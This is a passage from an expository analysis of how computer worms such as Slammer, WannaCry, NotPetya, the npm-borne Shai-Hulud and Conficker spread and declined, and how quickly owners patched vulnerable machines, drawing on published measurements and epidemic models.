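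A reboot could clear all three worms, at least if Witty had not yet damaged anything essential, but this did little to shorten an outbreak at its height because unpatched machines were soon attacked again. A rebooted SQL server without the patch would have received another Slammer packet after little more than a minute on average. For Code Red on the evening of 19 July, the wait would have been between 20 and 40 minutes, depending on how many of each host's probes were repeats.

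An unpatched server stayed clean after a reboot only once the worm's traffic had fallen. Port filters therefore protected some hosts from reinfection by Slammer, though not from the original infection. If a filter let through one packet in a thousand, an unpatched server behind it would stay clean for most of a day on average, instead of 78 seconds, which gave its owner time to install the patch. A filter at the edge of a site could not block attacks from infected machines inside the site.

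### What ended in each case

Witty fits the word "burnout" best. Its activity fell largely because the infected hosts stopped working. A machine with a ruined disk could not be reinfected until someone rebuilt it.

Code Red stopped probing in late July 2001, but machines remained infected, so the worm only appeared to be finished. It resumed on 1 August, and monitors were still recording its monthly cycle of stopping and restarting in early 2004.

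Slammer's flood ended within about three days, but machines stayed infected for much longer. DShield, a project that collects firewall logs from many networks, counted how many addresses sent packets to port 1434 each day. *Take Back Wednesday?* (Ullrich, 2016) and *Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) include some of the results.

| Period | Addresses seen per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | 20,000 to 30,000 | Ullrich |
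| 1 to 8 March 2011 | 109 to 158 | Shortt |
| 11 to 20 March 2011 | 30 to 52 | Shortt |
| November 2016 | about 50 | Ullrich |

Between 2004 and early 2011 the count fell by more than 99%, roughly halving every year. Slammer existed only in memory, and few servers can have run for eight years without a restart. Most of the hosts still infected in 2011 must therefore have caught the worm again after a reboot, or caught it for the first time long after 2003. This looks more like a small endemic population than a leftover from the original outbreak. Ullrich remarks that a couple of survivors are enough to infect new systems as soon as they come online, though this slightly overstates the speed. A host sending 4,000 scans a second would need about 12 days on average to hit a particular address, and fifty such hosts would need about six hours.

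Slammer's sudden fall in March 2011 remains unexplained. *The decline and fall of Slammer?*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, reports that the number of computers attacked per day dropped from over 200,000 to about 15,000. The number of attacking computers fell from 711 on 8 March to 296 on 12 March. Kaspersky thought the earthquake in Japan was an unlikely cause, because only about 150 of the targeted machines had been there. The patches Microsoft released on the day the decline began also seemed unlikely to be the cause, because none of them concerned SQL Server and the owners of the infected machines had evidently not installed patches for years. A filter at one large internet provider seemed unlikely too, because attacks fell in China, Russia, Brazil, the United States and Spain, and no known provider operates in all five countries.

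Another possibility is that someone may have switched off or filtered a few very busy machines in different countries, perhaps by coincidence, though nobody seems to have confirmed this. In Shortt's daily figures, the number of log entries fell by about 98% but the number of sending addresses fell by only about 70%, so the machines that disappeared had been much more active than those that remained. A reader who monitored traffic at a German university replied that a single address had sent two thirds of the Slammer traffic he saw just before it stopped.

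After 2011, it is harder to tell whether the traffic came from Slammer. Chindipha and Irwin (2017), in *An analysis on the re-emergence of SQL Slammer worm*, report that port 1434 packets at two South African network telescopes increased between 2014 and 2016, when they had expected a steady decline, and they attribute the traffic to the worm. Security Affairs relayed a report from the security company Check Point, which had detected a wave of Slammer attempts against 172 countries in late 2016. But researchers also scan the port, and in 2015 someone discovered that SQL Server could amplify floods of traffic against other targets, which gave attackers a new reason to use it. Ullrich removed the known research scanners from one day's list of addresses, found that none of the remaining 28 appeared to be online, and said he had no idea whether they were infected machines.

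Kristoff avoided this ambiguity by looking for the worm's exact 376 bytes. For several weeks up to early February 2023, he recorded traffic at about 300 widely scattered systems and found no copies. Even this small number of systems should have been enough to detect a single infected host. A host sending 4,000 random scans a second would hit one of the 300 addresses about once an hour, and one sending 730 a second would do so every five or six hours. The calculation is less certain because the worm's random-number generator was faulty, so one copy might never try some of the addresses. Kristoff also acknowledges that infected machines could survive on isolated networks or behind filters, but he considers the worm dead for practical purposes. Many of the port 1434 filters from 2003 were still in place.

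Some network operators still disagree about whether Slammer is spreading. In February 2026 a member of NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, wrote that anyone who watched the traffic outside their own network would still see it spreading. John (2026) replied that he had searched from many locations a few years earlier, found nothing, and would be interested in evidence to the contrary. He added that he would be very surprised if Code Red were still around, but did not mention having looked for it.

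## Worms that were switched off or stopped themselves: WannaCry, NotPetya and Shai-Hulud

A worm can stop spreading while many vulnerable hosts remain. Its code may contain a switch, a condition under which a copy stops running. Code Red had a switch tied to the calendar, and the 2017 worm WannaCry also had a switch. A worm's design may instead limit its reach, for instance to machines on the same company network. NotPetya, which followed WannaCry by about six weeks, had limited reach. Or a worm's copies may have to pass through a system whose operator can delete them. Shai-Hulud, which appeared in 2025, spreads through such a system, the central software package registry npm.

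### EternalBlue

WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for the Windows file-sharing service. It let an attacker run a program on an unpatched machine over the network, without a password or any action by the user. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) describes the patch, released on 14 March 2017. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, written for the security company Sophos, recounts that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen the exploit, allegedly from the US National Security Agency, and leaked it. Anyone building a worm could then use the leaked exploit instead of developing one, which is the hardest part.

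A worm that spreads through file sharing is especially effective inside organisations. Companies commonly block file sharing at their internet connection but leave it open between their own computers because staff need it. Once one machine inside is infected, the worm can attack many others it could not reach from outside.

### How a domain name stopped WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, in this case $300 in bitcoin. Each infected machine attacked other computers on its local network and at random addresses across the internet. Before encrypting files or spreading, the program tried to connect to a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered. It continued only if the connection failed, and otherwise exited.

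*How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) explains how this check ended the outbreak. MalwareTech is the pen name of Marcus Hutchins, then a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic. Lookups of the domain show that the worm began spreading at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May 2017. Hutchins obtained a copy that afternoon, noticed the unregistered domain and registered it. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand domains in the previous year to track botnets.

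A colleague who read the code initially concluded that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins tested this on his own machine. The worm did nothing while the domain was reachable, but when he blocked the connection and ran the worm again, it encrypted the machine.

Hutchins believes the check was a clumsy attempt to hide from researchers. Some sandboxes, the sealed environments where analysts run malware, answer every domain lookup, so malware can detect them by checking whether an unregistered domain replies. The Necurs malware does something similar with five random names. WannaCry always used the same name, so registering it once made every copy that could reach the domain behave as if it were in a sandbox. Mackenzie also finds this explanation more likely than a deliberate emergency stop, though only the worm's authors know.

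The port filters against Slammer went up after the worm had reached nearly all the hosts it could infect, but Hutchins registered the domain that WannaCry checked before spreading less than ten hours after the outbreak began, when many vulnerable machines were still unaffected. He warned that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again.

### Machines that could not reach the domain

The switch worked only where WannaCry could connect to the domain. Many companies route web traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server, which WannaCry could not use. On those networks the connection failed and the worm kept running, even though the domain was online. Stevens (2017) confirmed the cause by modifying a copy to use the proxy, after which it reached the domain and did not attack the machine.

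Microsoft therefore advised administrators not to block the domain, although blocking a domain that malware contacts is normally sensible. Those whose networks used a proxy could point the domain to an internal server, since any server that accepted the connection would trigger the switch. Kryptos Logic thought that some internet providers and firewall operators might have blocked the domain for a time, which would have exposed their users. The switch also did not protect an isolated network if someone brought an infected machine into it.

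Someone also had to keep the domain online, because if it had gone down, the worm would have encrypted files on the machines it attacked from then on and spread from them. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, describes repeated floods of junk traffic against the domain's servers, including one from a Mirai botnet. According to a TechCrunch article quoted in Pixel Envy's *WannaCry, Two Years Later*, police seized two of the servers in France because they thought the domain was helping the worm to spread.

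Defenders cannot rely on a switch like this. It existed because of a design mistake, depended on each victim's network settings, and did not stop altered copies, the first of which appeared within two days. Operators sometimes build in a working off command, like the one someone used against the Mozi botnet in 2023, but defenders usually need the operator's keys or cooperation to send it.

### Counting WannaCry's victims

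The domain also served as a sinkhole, but its logs began only when Hutchins registered it, so they can't be used to count the machines WannaCry had already encrypted. Kryptos Logic put that number at a few hundred thousand, and thought the widely reported 200,000 probably came from a summary of its own sinkhole data. According to Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported*, Kryptos Logic's chief executive, Salim Neino, told Congress in June 2017 that the worm might have affected one to two million systems before the registration. He extrapolated this figure from the speed of the attack in sampled data.

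In the two weeks after the registration, Kryptos Logic counted about 727,000 addresses that it considered likely victims. In testimony published by the House Science Committee Democrats, the company reported stopping more than 60 million infection attempts in the first month.

Most of the difference comes from repeated connections by the same computers. After the registration, an attack on an unpatched computer still started the program, which contacted the domain and exited without setting itself up to run again. The computer remained vulnerable, so the next attack produced another connection. The largest burst in the testimony, about 275,000 attempts in two days in June, came from a single American hospital, which is very unlikely to have had that many computers. One infected machine that could not reach the domain, perhaps because of a filter, could have caused a burst like this by attacking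 its neighbours repeatedly.

The connections continued, and Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a year-end review with the same main title, reports at least 100 million a month. It attributes them partly to people setting up new computers from Windows images made before the March patch. These computers could catch the worm before they installed their updates. Märtens and colleagues used this same loss of immunity to justify their SIS model.

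Patching alone did not remove the worm either. Mackenzie points out that a machine infected before its owner installed the patch would keep attacking others. Microsoft's emergency patches probably had little effect on the total. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) announced free updates for Windows XP and other versions the company no longer generally supported. But more than 97% of Sophos's detections during the outbreak came from Windows 7, which had received the patch in March.

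### Whether WannaCry ended

For most networks, the encryption ended the day the kill-switch domain was registered, but the worm continued in altered forms. On 14 May 2017 researchers examined a copy that ignored the kill switch but could not encrypt anything because its ransomware archive was corrupt. A day later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that its team had found another version with a different domain and had registered that domain too. Kryptos Logic reports that the versions with new domains hardly spread.

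The broken copy of 14 May spread much more widely than the original. Mackenzie analysed 5.1 million detections from October to December 2018, in which Sophos software blocked WannaCry on customers' computers. The original file accounted for only 40 of them, and the 14 May file for 29%. The detections involved 12,481 different files. The researchers obtained 2,725 of these files, which accounted for 97.8% of the detections. All 2,725 bypassed the switch and had a corrupt archive.

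Each defect helped the worm to last. A copy without the switch could spread from machines where the original would have exited. Because the ransomware did not work, owners had little reason to notice the worm, whereas encrypted files would have forced them to clean or rebuild the machine. Nobody seems to have designed this combination to help the worm survive. The edits to the switch suggest that someone altered the finished program without its source code. Sophos's researchers told SearchSecurity that copying errors during the worm's spread were one possible cause of the many slightly different archives.

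Mackenzie suggests that the broken copies slightly protected their hosts, because the original worm skips machines that already have WannaCry. Kryptos Logic, which published part of the worm's code, concludes instead that the worm attacks any vulnerable machine, infected or not, so the protective effect is doubtful.

The published figures measure several different things, and none is a count of infected machines.

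| Period | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in May 2017 | 727,000 | addresses that contacted the domain | Kryptos Logic |
| May to December 2017 | about 900 million | connections to the domain | Kryptos Logic |
| October to December 2018 | 5.1 million | blocked attacks on Sophos customers | Mackenzie |
| June 2019 | about 60 million | "detonations" that the switch reportedly prevented | Mackenzie |
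| August 2019 | 4.3 million | blocked attacks on Sophos customers | Mackenzie |

The figure for June 2019 comes from Jamie Hankins, who helped run the domain. Mackenzie takes it as a sign that thousands of computers may still have had the original worm. That is hard to reconcile with the 40 sightings of the original in Sophos's data, although Sophos saw only attacks on its own customers. The altered copies may explain part of the discrepancy. About half of those that Mackenzie examined no longer contained the original domain, but others could still contact it and ignored the result. Some of the 60 million connections may therefore have come from copies that the domain did not stop but that could not encrypt anything.

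An outbreak could still do damage when its payload was broken. On 3 August 2018 malware disrupted factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. PCrisk's *TSMC Suffers WannaCry Attack* and eTeknix's *TSMC Reports Full Recovery From Ransomware Attack* identify it as a variant of WannaCry that spread among unpatched Windows 7 machines. According to PCrisk, the machines rebooted continually, which made production tools unusable. TSMC's 2018 annual report attributes the incident to new equipment that was already infected and to firewalls that failed to contain the malware. The company had recovered every affected tool by 6 August and recorded a loss of about NT$2.6 billion. The registered domain gave no protection, either because this variant ignored it or because the machines could not reach it.

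WannaCry was still circulating in 2026. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* lists it as the second most common detection among the 71,860 users attacked by ransomware between April and June, at 7.14%, or about 5,100 people. Its share was 5.87% in the previous quarter, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. The rise could reflect a decline in other ransomware rather than more WannaCry. The 5,100 are users whose software blocked an attack. The number of infected machines spreading WannaCry could be much lower, because one machine can attack many others, or higher, because most of the world's computers do not run Kaspersky's products.

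### NotPetya and the limits of a company network

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017. Attackers had gained control of the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, and sent the worm to its customers as an update. Inside each company, it spread using EternalBlue and passwords collected from infected machines. An administrator's password could give it access to other computers even if they had the March patch. The worm then encrypted its hosts irreversibly, so paying the ransom was useless.

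WannaCry attacked random addresses across the internet, but NotPetya searched the networks it was already in. It could generally enter another company only if that company ran the accounting software or had a network link to an infected one. This limited the epidemic, even though the worm spread extremely well within a network.

The reproduction number can be applied to companies instead of machines. Suppose the software update infects n companies, and each infected company passes the worm to m others on average through network links. If m is below 1, the total number of infected companies is

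n + n m + n m² + … = n / (1 − m)

With 1,000 initial companies and m = 0.1, the total is about 1,111. The worm could infect every vulnerable machine in those companies and still never reach the rest of the internet. (These values are only an illustration.)

The damage depended on which companies NotPetya infected. Several multinationals had offices in Ukraine that were networked with the rest of the business. Kryptos Logic collected early estimates of at least $300 million for the courier company FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT, and $200 million to $300 million for the shipping line Maersk. The drug maker Merck reported $135 million in lost revenue. Together, these losses come to at least $635 million. A company that loses one computer in a hundred can usually keep working, but NotPetya could disable most of a network at once, including the servers staff would need to restore the other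 computers.

NotPetya left no lasting infected population comparable to WannaCry's. A wrecked machine could not spread the worm, and a rebuilt one was clean until the worm reached it again from elsewhere. Witty also destroyed its hosts, but it searched the whole internet and still reached nearly all the vulnerable ones. NotPetya's narrower search limited the size of its epidemic more than its destructiveness did.

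Defenders cannot count on attackers to limit how far a worm can reach, as WannaCry used the same exploit without that limit. Companies can impose their own limit by dividing their networks so that a machine in one office cannot connect freely to machines in another, though such barriers can fail, as the firewalls at TSMC did.

### Shai-Hulud and the central registry

JavaScript developers publish packages of ready-made code on npm, a registry run by GitHub. A single program may use hundreds of these packages. Shai-Hulud spread through npm in September 2025 and again that November, and related worms followed in 2026.

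The worm infects a machine when a developer or an automated build system installs an infected package. It then searches the machine for passwords and access tokens, digital keys that let software act on someone's behalf. If it finds a valid npm token, it lists the packages that the token's owner maintains, adds itself to them and publishes new versions in the owner's name. Anyone who installs one of these versions may spread the worm further. It does not fit neatly into GAO's distinction between worms and viruses, because some installations need a person's decision and others happen automatically.

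The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) gives the most detailed measurements, which cover a wave in May 2026. The security company Socket counted 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, all linked to one maintainer's account. Another company, SafeDep, found 637 versions of 317 packages, published within 22 minutes. At about one every two seconds, they appeared much faster than people could review them. After that, the worm could spread further only if other developers installed them.

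TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* notes that the number of machines that did so is unknown. The best clue is that the malware used stolen tokens to create more than 2,500 public GitHub repositories to hold stolen data. The security company StepSecurity treated this count as a lower bound on the number of affected environments. That would be correct if each environment had created at most one repository, but repeated runs in the same build system might have created several. The count may also miss environments that sent their data directly to the attacker, because the malware used repositories only as a fallback.

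Reports differ on how many npm packages ChainDrop, a variant from August 2026, infected. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, gives just over 400, and Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, gives 444. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives about three times as many. Some of the gap could come from counting versions instead of packages, since one package can have several infected versions.

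The two billion monthly installs are the packages' normal total, not a count of infections. Two billion a month is about 2.8 million an hour, so an infected version that stayed online for an hour could have reached at most a few million installations. The true number would be lower, because many programs keep using an older version and some machines install the same package repeatedly.

GitHub can delete an infected version of a package from the npm registry, which stops new downloads of it everywhere without any action by the owners of vulnerable machines. Defenders had no such power against Slammer or WannaCry. GitHub can also cancel stolen npm tokens so that the worm cannot use them to publish more copies. These measures work even if the worm's author made no mistakes. For any worm that has to spread through one registry, they are the most dependable of the three ways to stop it.

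Deleting a malicious package from npm does not clean machines that have already installed it or recover stolen passwords. SANDWORM_MODE, a worm found in February 2026 in 19 packages with names similar to popular ones, shows how an author might prepare for removal. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that on most machines the worm waited 48 to 96 hours before it began to spread. It also added a hook to developers' projects that could download the malware again after a cleanup. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes another routine that would delete the user's files if the malware lost access to both GitHub and npm. The author had left this routine switched off, but if it had been active, blocking the worm's access to both services could have caused victims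 to lose their files.

The registry's operator also has to keep finding new copies. By September 2026 npm was scanning packages for malware, yet Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that four new releases carried a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented and that had been absent for 111 days. The attackers still had their own copies of the code after the earlier packages were deleted, and anyone with a copy and a working npm account could try to publish it again.

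## How fast patching shrinks the pool of vulnerable machines

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry exploited flaws in software that ran on hundreds of thousands of machines with different owners, so no central operator could fix them. Each owner had to patch their own machines, and many took months or never did.

Patching shrinks the pool of vulnerable machines, but removing the malware alone does not, because the flaw stays open. Replacing a machine shrinks the pool if the new one runs software without the flaw. A firewall or router leaves the flaw open and protects the machine only from attackers on the other side of it.

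Outside observers often cannot tell whether infected machines have been replaced or just switched off. In the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Christmas Botnet Follow-up*, a reader reported about 10% fewer addresses scanning his networks and guessed that new PCs with their firewalls on had replaced infected ones. The centre's director, Marcus Sachs, agreed that the new PCs were still clean, but thought that many infected machines were just switched off and that the scanning would return within weeks.

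### Patches that came before the worms

Like most of the worms described so far, Slapper used a flaw that the software's maker had already patched. The 2002 worm attacked web servers through OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

| Worm | Patch | Outbreak | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 26 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 (first version), 19 July (fast version) | 16 and 23 days |
| Slapper | 30 July 2002 | 13 September 2002 | 45 days |
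| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | about 6 months |
| Witty | March 2004 | 20 March 2004 | about 1 day |
| Conficker | October 2008 | November 2008 | about 1 month |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |

A long interval between a patch and a worm did not prevent a large outbreak. Slammer's victims had six months to install the patch, and even Microsoft had not patched all its machines. A company spokesman said in a New York Times report posted to NANOG that Microsoft, like everyone else, struggled to get complete compliance. Many customers had still not installed the patch for the flaw WannaCry used almost two months after its release, according to Microsoft's *A Reminder to Update Your Systems to Prevent a Worm* (2019). The exploit had been public for the last four weeks of that time.

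Partial patching slows a worm without stopping it. Suppose owners have patched a share p of the pool before the outbreak. A worm that scans at random then finds victims at only 1 − p times the original rate, and its reproduction number falls to

R0 (1 − p)

If owners patch a fraction p of the vulnerable machines before a worm is released, its reproduction number falls from R0 to R0(1 − p). The worm fails to spread only if this is below 1, so p must exceed 1 − 1/R0. Witty's R0 was around 60, so owners would have had to patch more than 98% of the machines in advance. With two thirds patched, the reproduction number would still have been 20. The worm would have taken about three times as long to double and would then have infected nearly every unpatched machine.

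### The survey of Code Red's victims

Moore and colleagues measured how quickly owners patched their machines against Code Red. Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, they picked 10,000 addresses at random from the 359,000 infected on 19 July and probed each one to see whether its web server had the patch. Up to 31 July, the number of patched machines grew by an average of 1.5% a day. About 32% had the patch when the worm returned on 1 August, and the share then rose to 64%. They call the July response sluggish, given that the news media had widely predicted the worm's return.

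How much the second outbreak sped up patching depends on what "1.5% a day" means. If it means percentage points, the July pace alone would have raised the patched share from 32% to 64% in about three weeks. If it means that the number of patched machines grew by 1.5% a day, that pace would have raised the share to only about 49% by 28 August. The second reading fits the word "sluggish" better and makes the effect of the worm's return much clearer.

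Countries differed widely on 14 August:

| Country | Patched |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 66% |
| United States | 60% |
| Canada | 58% |
| Germany | 56% |
| Netherlands | 46% |
| Japan | 39% |
| Australia | 37% |
| Korea | 20% |
| Taiwan | 15% |
| China | 13% |

Moore and colleagues attribute the gap to poor communication of warnings outside the English-speaking world. That may explain part of it, but English-speaking Australia was behind Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Patching rates also varied by type of owner. By the same date, owners had patched 81% of the infected machines with .edu addresses, which belong mostly to American universities, compared with 56% in .com and 51% in .net.

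These percentages cover only the web servers that answered. At AOL addresses, 39% of the probes timed out and machines refused the other 61%. Some owners had probably turned off a web server they did not need, some providers were filtering the traffic, and some addresses had passed to other customers. The survey therefore measures the progress of patching but not the additional effect of isolation. It also began with machines whose owners had not patched them in the first 23 days, so it does not measure how many servers escaped Code Red because they had been patched in time.

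### Two waves around Slapper

Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed one set of machines from the announcement of a flaw until after a worm had used it. He found 891 web servers running OpenSSL through a search engine and tested them at least twice a day for the flaw announced on 30 July 2002. Administrators fixed 16% on the first day, 23% within a week and just under a third within two weeks. The pace kept slowing, and after three weeks hardly anyone else installed a fix. The vulnerable share after t days closely followed

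V = 36 e^(−0.11 t) + 60

In this formula, 36% of the servers belonged to administrators who were going to act, and about every six days, half of those who had not yet acted did so. The constant 60 is the percentage of servers that nobody was fixing, and almost 60% were still vulnerable when Slapper appeared on 13 September.

The worm set off a second wave of patching. Within a few weeks the vulnerable share had fallen below 40%, and Rescorla projected that it would level off at 32%. He inferred that administrators fall into three groups of roughly equal size: those who act when they hear of a flaw, those who wait until someone exploits it, and those who never act. Waiting can be sensible, because patches sometimes break things. Sean Donelan, a network operator, had noticed a similar split and called it the 40/40 rule. In *AV/FW Adoption Sudies* (2004), he estimates that about 40% of machines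 are patched before an exploit appears and says the pattern hardly varies with timing or publicity. He offers this as a rule of thumb, without data.

How quickly a server was patched depended heavily on who ran it. After 27 days, 71% of the servers in small groups of one to four were still vulnerable, compared with 15% of the 69 servers run by the hosting company Verio. One administrator at a large host can fix dozens of machines in an afternoon. Servers that were already up to date were also much more likely to get the fix. Administrators could have closed the hole by changing one setting instead of installing a patch, but no more than ten servers ever appeared to have that change. Rescorla suspects that most administrators did not know about this option, since over 90% of the vendors' notices did not mention that the problem lay in an optional feature.

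### The tail after Heartbleed

Heartbleed, another flaw in OpenSSL, became public on 7 April 2014. It let attackers read a server's memory but not run programs on it, so it could not carry a worm. It is still useful for studying how quickly servers are patched, because researchers scanned the whole internet for it. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. Two days later the figure was 11.5%. It had fallen to 3.1% by 4 June, mostly in the first two weeks.

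Ten networks held more than half the vulnerable servers, so a few companies again had a large effect. When several of them patched on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day. Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether the remaining owners had not patched because they did not know their servers were vulnerable. They notified operators in two batches, using the second as a comparison group while it waited, and notified operators patched 47% more often than those still waiting. Some servers therefore stayed vulnerable because their operators did not know, though most people who run neglected servers are hard to reach.

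By June the decline had nearly stopped. Constantin (2014) reports that owners had fixed almost 300,000 servers in the first month but only about 9,000 in the latest one, with some 300,000 still vulnerable. If owners had kept fixing 3% of the remaining servers each month, around 35,000 would have been left after six years. *BlueKeep is still haunting thousands of enterprise systems* (Afifi-Sabet) reports that the search engine Shodan still listed 204,878 vulnerable machines more than six years after the patch. Shodan's records can be out of date, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but only very large errors could account for the difference.

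### Firewalls, routers and automatic updates

Big network worms became rarer after 2004. In HITB's *The strange decline of computer worms* (2005), Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure says that, with one exception, little new had appeared since Sasser in May 2004. In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default. The firewall blocked most unsolicited connections, even to services that had flaws.

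Symantec, quoted in CRN's *Symantec*, credits the patches and firewall rules in Windows XP Service Pack 2, among other measures, with a sudden drop in scanning by bots. eWeek's *The End of the Worm Era* reports that in March 2006, 3% of cleanups by Microsoft's malware removal tool were on PCs with Service Pack 2 and 63% were on older versions of XP. If the two groups were the same size, the older PCs needed cleaning 21 times as often, but the sizes are unknown. People who install updates are probably also more careful in other ways.

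Microsoft also credited automatic updates and greater awareness, according to eWeek's *Sasser*. The company said recovery took 38 days after Blaster, an August 2003 worm, and five days after Sasser. Both outbreaks came before Service Pack 2, so its default firewall cannot explain the faster recovery.

Home routers had a similar effect to firewalls. A router that shares one address among several PCs drops incoming connections that none of them requested, which hides the PCs from a scanning worm. Network operators disagree about how much this mattered. In a 2013 exchange on NANOG, William Herrin thought it obvious that home routers had ended port scanning as a serious threat, but another member replied that the decline matched the release of Service Pack 2 more closely. Home routers and Service Pack 2 spread over the same few years, so timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

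Firewalls and routers shrank the pool of machines that a worm could reach from the internet, but the machines behind them could still infect one another, and Conficker and WannaCry later spread this way. Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, found only 5,565 internet-facing machines still vulnerable to EternalBlue. But WannaCry still circulates, presumably largely among machines that internet scans can't reach.

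### BlueKeep, a worm that never came

On 14 May 2019, Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows remote desktop service that an attacker could exploit without a password. Microsoft warned that a worm could use it as WannaCry had used EternalBlue. According to NetSec.news, Robert Graham of Errata Security scanned the internet and found about 950,000 vulnerable machines among seven million that answered on the remote desktop port.

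Owners were slow to patch the BlueKeep bug in Windows. Threatpost's *Wormable BlueKeep Bug Still Threatens Legions of Windows Systems* reports that 805,665 machines were still vulnerable on 2 July, 167,164 fewer than on 31 May. Of those 167,164 machines, 92,082 were still online with the patch installed. The other 45% could no longer be seen, whether because they were behind a firewall, had a new address or had been retired. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a study of exposed servers that run language models, also separates patched machines from missing ones. It classifies each address as running a vulnerable version, running a fixed version or absent.

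The number of machines vulnerable to BlueKeep fell by more than 5,000 a day in June, but by only about 831 a day between 2 and 23 July, according to Bitsight's *State of BlueKeep Exposure & Insight Into Affected Systems*. A year and a half after the disclosure, over 245,000 machines were still vulnerable, according to Security Affairs.

Attacks came in the autumn, but they did not spread by themselves. Microsoft (2019) traced them to people who scanned for open machines and used an exploit published on 6 September to install a program that mines cryptocurrency. The exploit was unstable, and Microsoft saw crashes of the remote desktop service rise from 10 to 100 a day after its release.

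Patching cannot explain why no BlueKeep worm followed. Engadget's *The first in-the-wild BlueKeep cyberattack isn't as dangerous as feared* (2019) cites a count of 735,000 vulnerable machines in August, about twice as many as Code Red infected and ten times Slammer's known total. Replacing older versions of Windows helped somewhat, since Windows 8 and 10 were immune, according to Sophos' *A million devices still vulnerable to ‘wormable’ RDP hole* (2019). Those immune machines would have limited a worm's spread inside company networks, but the count of 735,000 already excludes them.

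The unstable exploit is a better explanation, because a crashed machine cannot infect others. But instability only lowers the infection rate, and a worm with a high R0 can spread even if many of its attacks fail. Rescorla notes that when Slapper did not recognise a server's version, it attacked by guessing, which probably just crashed the server, and that the worm spread anyway.

The attackers' aims probably also mattered. Microsoft linked the BlueKeep attacks to a September cryptocurrency-mining campaign that had used the same control servers, so this group already had a way to make money. Mining software makes money only while it goes unnoticed, and a worm that crashes machines across the world attracts attention. The same reasoning would apply to SMBGhost, another Windows flaw suited to a worm, which became public in 2020. In October of that year, Kopriva still hoped that no worm would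 use it. But nobody has shown that an attacker had a reliable exploit for either flaw and chose not to build a worm.

News of the BlueKeep attacks did not produce a second wave of patching like the one after Slapper. Kopriva (2019), in *Did the recent malicious BlueKeep campaign have any positive impact*, divided the number of vulnerable machines by the number answering on the same port, to correct for Shodan's uneven scanning. This share had been falling steadily for months and fell no faster after the reports. The attacks installed a mining program, which may have seemed less urgent than a worm, or the owners who respond to such news may already have patched.

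### Exploitation and patching in 2025 and 2026

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch exists. In July 2025, according to reports that Kopriva cites, they were exploiting one in Microsoft's SharePoint server software while customers were still waiting for a fix. They also keep trying old flaws for years. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) recorded attempts in India against Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by many programs, from its disclosure in December 2021 until October 2025. Over that time, mass scanning gave way to more selective probing. These attempts do not measure how many vulnerable machines remain, but attackers evidently still expected to find some.

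These observations do not show whether AI-assisted discovery has shortened the time to exploitation or to patching. That would require comparing similar flaws from before and after attackers and defenders had such tools, which neither the Log4Shell study nor *Ollama in the Wild* was designed to do.

By Rescorla's figures, a faster exploit would have mattered mainly in the first six weeks after the OpenSSL patch. A worm released 45 days after the patch found almost 60% of the servers vulnerable. It would have found about 68% after two weeks, 77% after one week and 84% after one day. Releasing it after one day instead of six weeks would therefore have enlarged the pool of vulnerable servers by about 40%. An attacker would have gained very little by releasing it at six weeks rather than six months, because hardly anyone patched in between.

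## Why Conficker outlived its makers

Conficker's operators fell silent about six months after releasing it, yet the worm was still spreading in 2026. It attacked a flaw in the Windows file and print sharing service that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the outbreak. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, by Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, points out that PCs that installed updates automatically were safe from this attack. But the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

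### Growth without a decline

Before the outbreak, Aben's telescope saw about 2,000 addresses an hour sending the kind of probe that Conficker used. On 21 November 2008 the number rose along an S-shaped curve to 114,911 in the hour after 17:00 UTC. It then stayed high for weeks, rising and falling only with the time of day. Unlike Code Red, Conficker did not stop on a set date, and unlike Slammer, it did not choke the networks it used. It also survived reboots, because it installed itself to run every time Windows started.

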